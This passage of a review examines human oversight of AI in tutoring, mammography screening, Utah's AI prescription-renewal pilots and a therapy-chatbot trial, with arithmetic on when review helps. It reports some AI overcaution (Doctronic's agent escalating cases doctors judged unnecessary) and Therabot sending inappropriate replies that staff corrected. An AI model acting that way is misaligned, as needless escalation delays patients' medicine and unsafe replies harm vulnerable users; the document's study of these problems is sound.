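Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied a related choice, whether students ask an AI tutor for help, in a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, which is built into Khan Academy's practice exercises. Nearly all students (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student messaged it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Some students might be more willing to ask a person, while others might be less willing because a person may know their classmates or have other students waiting.

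Students, like professionals who get advice only on request, may not realise that they need help. Even when the software shows a student that her answer is wrong, a tutor following a purely reactive policy won't come unless she asks.

### Taking turns with the software

If a timetable sets when a person steps in, no one has to notice that help is needed or ask for it. *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of this arrangement with ninth-graders in Chicago and New York. Four students shared a table with one tutor during a daily 50-minute class. Two worked with the tutor while the other two used ALEKS, an adaptive maths program, and the pairs swapped the next day. Most tutors were recent graduates, with about 100 hours of training.

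Students in the first year's group who took part scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on end-of-year maths tests than they would have without the programme, a rise of about seven percentile points. The average gain for everyone offered a place, including those who never attended, was 0.19 standard deviations. The second year's group had no end-of-year tests because of the pandemic, but the effect on their mid-year maths grades was similar to the first group's.

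The alternating programme cost about $2,200 per student a year. An earlier version, in which every student worked with a tutor daily in a pair, cost about $3,500 and needed twice as many tutors. Bhatt and colleagues describe the saving as about 30%, although these figures imply 37%. The daily version raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations in the earlier trial, so the alternating version seems to have kept most of the benefit. However, its effects on maths grades and course failures were only about half as large, and the comparison is between separate trials with different students.

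The trial can't show how much the software contributed, because no group had a tutor every other day and ordinary classes in between. The programme had larger effects in groups where students used ALEKS more, which suggests that the software helped, but those groups may also have been better organised in other ways. Even with a tutor at the same table, students averaged 29 hours on ALEKS, about two-thirds of the planned 45.

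The results also complicate the case for giving weaker students more of the tutor's time. When all students got equal time with the tutor, those in all four quarters of the earlier test score range gained about the same, 0.22 to 0.24 standard deviations. But students with better grades and attendance used ALEKS more. Weaker students may learn just as much from an hour with a tutor but need more encouragement when they work without one.

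### Tutors on a screen

Remote tutors are easier to recruit and can move between students in different schools. *The Effects of In-School Virtual Tutoring on Student Reading Development* (Ready, McCormick and Shmoys, 2024) reports a randomized trial of BookNook, an online programme in which human tutors teach reading live. The trial covered 1,777 students in grades 1 to 4 at six Californian charter schools. Students whose groups had access to BookNook scored 0.05 standard deviations higher in reading after about ten weeks of tutoring.

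The BookNook trial's 0.05 is much less than the 0.23 in Chicago and New York, but teaching remotely is only one of many differences between the programmes. BookNook's students were younger, the subject was reading, and the programme was far shorter. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 0.05 includes students who were offered tutoring but seldom used it. The trial is evidence about teaching through a screen and provides little evidence about dividing work between tutors and AI.

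Ready and colleagues also report a gain of 0.26 standard deviations for students who completed at least 20 sessions, the recommended minimum. Gurung and colleagues cite this as a sign that virtual tutoring can match in-person tutoring. But only 20% of students reached 20 sessions, and 0.26 is roughly the overall gain of 0.05 divided by that share. This calculation assumes that students who completed fewer sessions, even 19, gained nothing. If they did gain, 0.26 is too high. The What Works Clearinghouse's *The Effects of In-School Virtual Tutoring on Student Reading Development* (2026), a US government review, gives the trial its top rating for design, which supports the 0.05 much more than the 0.26.

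Low attendance seems to have depended on staff as well as students. Almost half of the variation in use was between the supervised study periods in which the tutoring took place, so some staff were evidently much better than others at getting students to their sessions. Staff may therefore decide how much human attention a student gets, even if the programme's design doesn't give them that role.

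A larger project suggests that distance matters less. Bhatt, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*, found virtual tutoring about as effective as in-person tutoring, and programmes costing $1,200 per student as effective as those costing $2,000. But students received far fewer minutes of tutoring, and gained less, than students in past studies. With so little tutoring, differences between the programmes would be hard to detect.

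### Glasses that show who is stuck

Software can also direct a professional's attention. Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested an early version of this idea with 286 middle school students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers. The students practised maths with software that gave them hints and feedback, and some of the teachers wore smart glasses called Lumilo. Carnegie Mellon University's *These Glasses Give Teachers* describes how a teacher could look around the room and see icons showing which students were on track, were stuck or seemed to have given up.

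Students learned more when their teachers saw this live analysis than when teachers used the same software in the usual way. According to Tes, a British education magazine, teachers with the glasses spent more of their time with students who had started out weaker, and the gap between weaker and stronger students narrowed. The software changed what teachers noticed, but they still decided whom to help and what to say.

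Holstein and his colleagues suggest that some of the gains may come from students knowing that a teacher was monitoring their work, and not only from better-directed help. Students whose teachers had glasses that showed only basic data were also less likely to "game" the program, for example by clicking through hints until it revealed the answer. If monitoring explains part of the benefit, a teacher who visibly walked around checking screens might achieve some of it without the glasses.

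The glasses can also draw attention away from a student whose problem the software doesn't detect. A student who gets the right answers by trying one number after another might look on track to the software. A teacher with 25 students and no icons might happen to notice the guessing, but one who follows the icons would go to someone else. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a federal grant of almost $2 million to develop and pilot such a tool by mid-2027.

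### One radiologist or two?

The largest test of letting software determine how much human attention each case gets is the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. The AI in the trial was image-analysis software, not a conversational agent.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial led by Lund University researchers, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to the university, but it could not clear a woman or call her back by itself.

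*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for more than 105,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the figures for cancers found.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
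|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of mammograms in the AI group had only one reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found a smaller increase in detection, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

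Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't find but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome, because finding more cancers at screening is most useful if fewer appear later. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The result shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, but it doesn't establish that it was better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledge the trial was too small to show that.

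Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found, so it is less independent evidence of benefit than it seems. Some of these cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The European position paper takes the more favourable view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

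The trial also tested the risk score and the marks on the images together. Removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the extra detection probably came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at images with high scores. The saving in work came from the risk score. A hospital that used the score but turned off the marks could not assume it would find as many cancers.

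The people who set the threshold decided in advance when a woman would get a second reader, and nobody made that choice case by case. A software update can change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version from the trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under the Swedish rule more than half of the women with these cancers would have had a single reader.

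## What happens when the AI acts without prior human approval?

In the Swedish screening trial, software decided how many radiologists read a mammogram, but at least one always did. Other agents send a prescription or a message before any person has seen it. People can still set limits in advance, take over difficult cases and check decisions afterwards. They therefore have more influence than Feng and colleagues' observer, who can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

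| Step | Prescription renewals in Utah, planned final phase | Therabot, a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Agent checks the prescription and questions the patient | Agent talks with the patient |
| Interpret it | Agent | Agent |
| Choose what to do | Agent renews the prescription or hands the case to a doctor | Agent |
| Carry it out | Agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy | Agent replies; patient tries what it suggests |
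| Check the result | Agent asks about effects and side effects at the next renewal | Patient fills in questionnaires |
| Oversight | Doctors review a sample afterwards | Staff read the messages afterwards |

### Which renewals the agent may handle

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. Doctronic offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, both sides had signed the agreement in October 2025.

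The original list had 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and five drugs that help prevent blood clots. The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug restricted by law because of the risk of abuse). After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

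To renew a prescription, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network for prescription records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness, and any blood tests the drug requires. If everything fits the guidelines, the agent approves the renewal.

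A case goes to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, looks too complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and they can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. But if the agent can't read the label or confirm who the patient is, it only gives an apology and an email address for technical support. That prevents a wrong renewal but doesn't help someone who is about to run out of tablets.

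The patient from the earlier example, who takes lisinopril and daily ibuprofen, could use this service because both drugs are on the list. The agent is supposed to ask about other medicines and overdue tests, so it should notice the problem if the patient answers fully. But ibuprofen bought in a supermarket wouldn't appear in prescription records, and Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out details they don't realise are important.

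The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this weakness by evaluating whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. It weighs the advantages of requiring it against how much information US prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. That comparison is fair because a doctor who renews a prescription between appointments may not ask the patient anything. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board, later listed better requirements for health records and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot.

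### From approval to spot checks

The agreement reduces doctors' oversight in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the agent sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the agreement also requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second-phase review as a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires a review of every renewal.

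Accounts also differ on how long the first phase lasts. The signed agreement sets it at the first 250 patients, followed by 1,000 more in the second phase. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* instead gives 250 renewals for each class of drug, which matches the current rule because the state has since changed the contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves.

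The new rule is much safer. Under the old one, most of the first 250 patients might have asked for common blood-pressure or cholesterol drugs, and the agent could then have started renewing blood thinners without prior approval after doctors had checked only a handful of those renewals. If the new rule's groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The state has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

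Still, 250 prescriptions are too few to rule out rare dangers. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Another 1,000 without a dangerous renewal would lower that limit to about 0.24%, or one in 400.

Spot checks in the third phase are useful for estimating how often the agent makes mistakes, but they would miss most individual ones. If the agent renews 5,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Even if a doctor recognises the mistake, the patient may already have been taking the tablets for weeks. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every interaction, which could catch more mistakes, though it might make some of the same errors as the agent.

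### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent proposed renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

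Out of 100 requests, the agent proposed about 72 renewals, and doctors agreed with 65 or 66 of them. It escalated 28, of which doctors thought about nine were unnecessary. A doctor still had to approve every renewal, so these figures are not direct evidence of what happens to patients when nobody does. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare.

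The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. They also relied on the information the agent had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient never mentioned taking ibuprofen, a doctor could correctly agree with the agent based on that information, and the renewal would still be unsafe. To find such cases, someone would have to question a sample of patients again or compare the agent's notes with the patients' full medical records.

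A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. This way of counting favors the agent, because only the disagreements got a second opinion. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 91% of cases in which the first agreed with the agent, they would probably have questioned some of those renewals too.

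The state told its medical board that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. The published procedure can't establish this. Measuring how often doctors agree with each other would require two doctors to judge the same random sample of cases independently, preferably without seeing the agent's recommendation.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic classified the disagreements between the agent and its doctors as posing no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes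 about conveniences such as service at any hour and in several languages.

The unnecessary escalations are less worrying than wrong renewals, but they use doctors' time and delay patients' medicine. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state said it wasn't in a hurry to do that. Loosening the rules would change which patients get a renewal without a doctor, so the agreement rate measured under the stricter rules might no longer apply.

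### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live, although Doctronic's proposal had described it as a chance for the board to learn. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that review, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

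The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They promised more consultation, noted that the board's role was advisory, and objected that the members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

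The reply is a good answer to any fear that patients were already receiving unchecked renewals, but a weaker one to the board's main point, which also applies to the later phases, when the agent would do the reassessing. The underlying disagreement is about whether a set of questions and guidelines can replace a clinician's judgement for a stable patient. The board may also be comparing the agent with an ideal renewal. Doctronic claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and an agent that always asks about side effects could improve on that. Only a comparison with ordinary renewals could settle the matter, and the pilot has no comparison group.

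The American College of Physicians took a position between the two, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. This would allow the first phase to continue and put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the doctors. The state has since begun an independent review, and the board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

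### Who answers for a renewal that no doctor approved?

Every prescription renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when the doctor may never have seen it. The state reasons that doctors approve such renewals indirectly, through the protocol they set for the agent. But in its agreement with Doctronic, the state promised not to discipline clinicians for unprofessional conduct if their only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber. The promise covers only those who don't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. Read literally, it would not protect a doctor who phones a worried patient about a renewal, which could discourage such calls.

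The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the waiver. The wording of the standards may not have changed, but the state has agreed not to enforce some of them in these cases.

Patients can still sue for malpractice, because neither Doctronic nor its doctors have immunity. The company must carry insurance that covers AI-related harm or be able to pay for such harm itself. It must also log every decision the agent makes, which could help a court work out whether a mistake came from the questions, the guidelines or the patient's answers.

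Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, questioned these arrangements in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, leaving it unclear who would be responsible for errors. She also found little pre-launch evidence of how well the system worked. Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, but diagnosing urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

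Mello also objected that easy renewals could reduce preventive care. Doctors use the end of a prescription as a reason to see patients and check on other problems. The limit on consecutive renewals should reduce this risk but won't remove it. Another of Mello's concerns was "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny the tool received at first.

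The state has acted on some of this criticism. It revised the terms to clarify liability and now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Its slides also list Mello as a member of its advisory group on health care AI.

### Stricter tests for newer pilots

A second company, Legion Health, has permission to renew psychiatric medicines for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Its agent must hand the case over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

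On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to diagnose women with pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its system may start treatment as well as continue it. The system scores a patient's acne from photographs taken at five angles and selects a cream or gel from a short list. The pilot excludes minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

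| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew acne creams and gels |
| Phase one | Doctor approves 250 prescriptions per group | Doctor approves the first 250 requests | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| Phase two | Doctors review all renewals afterwards | Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards | Doctors review all prescriptions afterwards |
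| Phase three | Doctors review 5–10% a month | Doctors review a random sample each month | Doctors review at least 10% |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set Legion's thresholds. These and Nolla's thresholds are higher than the 91% agreement with doctors that Doctronic's agent achieved. That rate would be too low for phase two under Legion's standard, but it covers all of Doctronic's drugs together, and the agent may have done better on some groups of drugs than others. Doctronic's signed agreement lists the rate as something to measure but sets no minimum. The rate also depends on how agreement is defined, and would rise to 97% if a case counted as agreement when either of two doctors approved.

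An agreement rate also treats a request for one more blood test the same as a dangerous interaction. Nolla's second condition partly corrects this, because the company can't advance if the agent misses even one hard stop, a rule that requires it to hand over a patient who shouldn't get the drug. In both designs, reviewers who know that their judgements decide whether the company can advance may feel some pressure to agree. Doctors with no ties to the company would be better placed to set the rate. The Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with outside evaluators alongside the October pilots.

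Oversight can also increase again in treatment pilots such as Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription. This safeguard works only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the agent.

The expansion to first-time prescriptions came nine months after the state promoted a programme limited to renewals. Each company has its own agreement and had to go through a new review, so this isn't quite the scope creep that Mello described. But the state is moving to riskier tasks before publishing any results from renewals without prior approval. Doctronic's first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it.

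### Therapy with staff reading afterwards

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that treats patients by writing its own replies and sending them without prior human approval. The trial included 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half had access to Therabot for four weeks, while the others were on a waiting list.

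Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three conditions. After four weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, so many of them evidently found it worth talking to. But people on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, so some of the difference could come from Therabot users expecting to improve or having regular conversations. The trial also can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

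In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, staff read its messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as medical advice. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of Therabot and staff oversight.

Reviewing messages after they were sent worked well enough for the trial, but a delay could be fatal when someone is suicidal. A service with 100,000 users would also need far more staff to read every message, or software to select the urgent ones. If it used software, its safety would depend on how reliably the software caught those messages.

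### An hour of tutoring without a teacher

In the LearnLM trial, a teacher approved every message, so the trial couldn't measure how well the AI taught alone. StudentBench, a study from September 2026, comes closer to measuring this by comparing one hour of AI tutoring, one hour of human tutoring and no tutoring.

The study found no clear difference between AI and human tutoring, but it did not show that the two were equivalent for the verbal section of the test. A school therefore couldn't use the study to justify replacing human tutors in both subjects.

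The comparison also mixes the effect of the tutor with the effect of the medium, because participants chatted with the AI in writing but met the human tutors by video. Seeing and hearing a tutor might help a student concentrate, or it might use up time on small talk that a text chat avoids. Adding a group whose human tutors typed would help separate the two effects.

The participants were adults who received only an hour of tutoring. Over a term, a human tutor could get to know a student's habits, and a teenager might lose interest in the AI or start asking it for answers, as many students with the unguarded chatbot did in Bastani and colleagues' trial. A company also ran the study on its own platform, so an independent replication with schoolchildren would be more convincing. Still, StudentBench gives some reason to think that prior approval isn't always necessary for short, focused practice,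 where a poor explanation does little harm.

### Steps that the law reserves for people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates some of these decisions, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (relying too much on the system's output), ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

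In education, the high-risk uses are deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned (including when the result steers their further learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. An AI that grades a student's answers and moves the student to a lower course probably counts as high-risk, while one that only explains how to expand 2(x + 3) probably doesn't. After a delay that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, the duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

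Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A school could let software grade a test and have a teacher review the results afterwards, as long as the teacher is able and authorized to overrule the software. People could disagree about whether that is enough in a particular case, because the law sets no minimum share of decisions to review.

Illinois is much stricter about therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and some supporting tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, detect clients' emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews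 and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

A commercial service that worked like Therabot would therefore be illegal in Illinois, even if staff read every message within minutes. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The ban protects people from unsupervised treatment, but it may also encourage companies to call a similar chatbot a "wellness" product, which could leave its users with less oversight.

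California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field must make that decision, taking into account the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Insurers may still use software in the process, but it can't base its conclusions only on data about groups of patients.

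The California rule focuses human judgement on decisions that go against the patient. That makes sense for insurance, where a wrong refusal can deprive someone of treatment and a wrong approval mostly costs money. For prescriptions, a wrong approval can be more dangerous than a wrong refusal. Doctronic's agent sends doubtful cases to a doctor, but in the final phase most of the renewals it approves would reach the pharmacy without a doctor reviewing them first.

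## When does human review improve the result, and when does it worsen it?

A reviewer can correct an AI's mistakes but can also spoil correct answers, as the overseeing doctors sometimes did with g-AMIE's diagnoses. Whether review improves the result depends partly on how often each happens and how often the AI is wrong to begin with.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and h the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors that remain after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

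error rate after review = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)h

Human review reduces errors only if es is greater than (1 − e)h, where e is the error rate without review, s is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, and h is the share of right decisions the reviewer makes wrong. If a doctor reviews 1,000 prescription renewals, corrects 60% of the wrong ones (s = 0.6) and introduces errors into 5% of the right ones (h = 0.05), review reduces errors only if more than about 77 of the renewals (7.7%) were wrong beforehand.

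| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones the doctor puts right | 60 | 12 |
| Right ones the doctor spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong after review | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The doctor's s and h are the same in both columns, but review improves the first AI's results and nearly triples the second one's errors. With these values, review helps only when the AI's error rate is above h/(s + h), or about 7.7%. For the doctor to improve on an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, h would have to be below about 1.2%.

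The formula can be misleading because it counts all errors equally. In the second column, the doctor fixes 12 renewals and spoils 49, so review is still worthwhile if the average mistake the doctor catches would do more than about four times the harm of the average mistake the doctor adds. Catching a dangerous drug interaction could easily justify four unnecessary blood tests. The formula also leaves out delay and accountability. A patient may run out of tablets while waiting for approval, and a hospital may want a licensed person to answer for each decision even if that person rarely improves it.

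Reviewers sometimes have information that the AI lacks. A tutor may remember what a student got wrong yesterday, and a doctor may notice that a patient looks ill. Such information raises s, but a doctor who reads only the agent's notes doesn't have it. Both s and h can also change for the same person. Someone who finds one mistake in 50 drafts may read the next 50 less carefully than someone who finds ten.

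### How many wrong answers do reviewers catch?

Automation bias lowers s. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
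|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

For the very experienced radiologists, s was about 0.46 and h about 0.18. The formula implies that they would improve an AI's ratings only if the AI was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 50%. These values are too pessimistic for most purposes, because competent radiologists can disagree about a rating, which inflates h. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also probably lose its users' trust.

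Reviewers do better on some other tasks. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which implies an s of about 0.75, but 10% of the cases still led to unnecessary drugs. How hard an answer is to check may explain some of the variation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is difficult to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often.

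Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with X-rays and test results. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). On these figures, AI predictions would improve average accuracy only if fewer than about one in five came from the biased model.

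Doctors also have trouble with a chatbot's mistakes, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7).

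If the average covers all six cases and the loss came only from the three with planted errors, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, so the effect on them was probably larger than the average. But no group worked without AI, so some of the difference could be the benefit of good advice that the group given planted errors didn't receive. The trial therefore shows that doctors didn't fully correct the planted errors, but not whether they would have done better without advice.

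### An agent that shows its sources

These experiments mostly concern single answers. An agent also produces a record of its searches and calculations, which could make mistakes easier to find. But in the studies of medical agents that Fan and colleagues reviewed, researchers assessed clinicians' oversight less consistently than the agents' accuracy.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors respond to such a record. Three physicians reviewed 315 difficult exam-style cases with images. For each case, they compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools such as literature search and clinical calculators. They also ranked the final answers from both versions and from GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them.

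The physicians preferred the tool-using agent's reasoning in 265 cases (84%), most often because it cited literature or guidelines. But its final answer was right in only about 110 cases, as graded by another language model against the official answers. So in at least 155 cases, the physicians preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The agent's sources may have been real and relevant without supporting its conclusion. In one of the better cases, the agent found that its first choice of heart drug was dangerous for a patient with asthma and changed its plan, and the physician could see why.

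The physicians ranked 23.9% of the agent's wrong answers first, which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. They ranked all but 4.6% of its right answers first. But the physicians were ranking answers, not correcting them, so these figures don't translate into an s of about 0.76 and an h of about 0.05. A wrong answer can come first because the other two are worse, and a physician who ranks it last may still not know the right one. When two models are both right, only one can come first, which may be why the physicians seemed to distrust 52.9% of the right answers from the model without tools.

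### When people make a good answer worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

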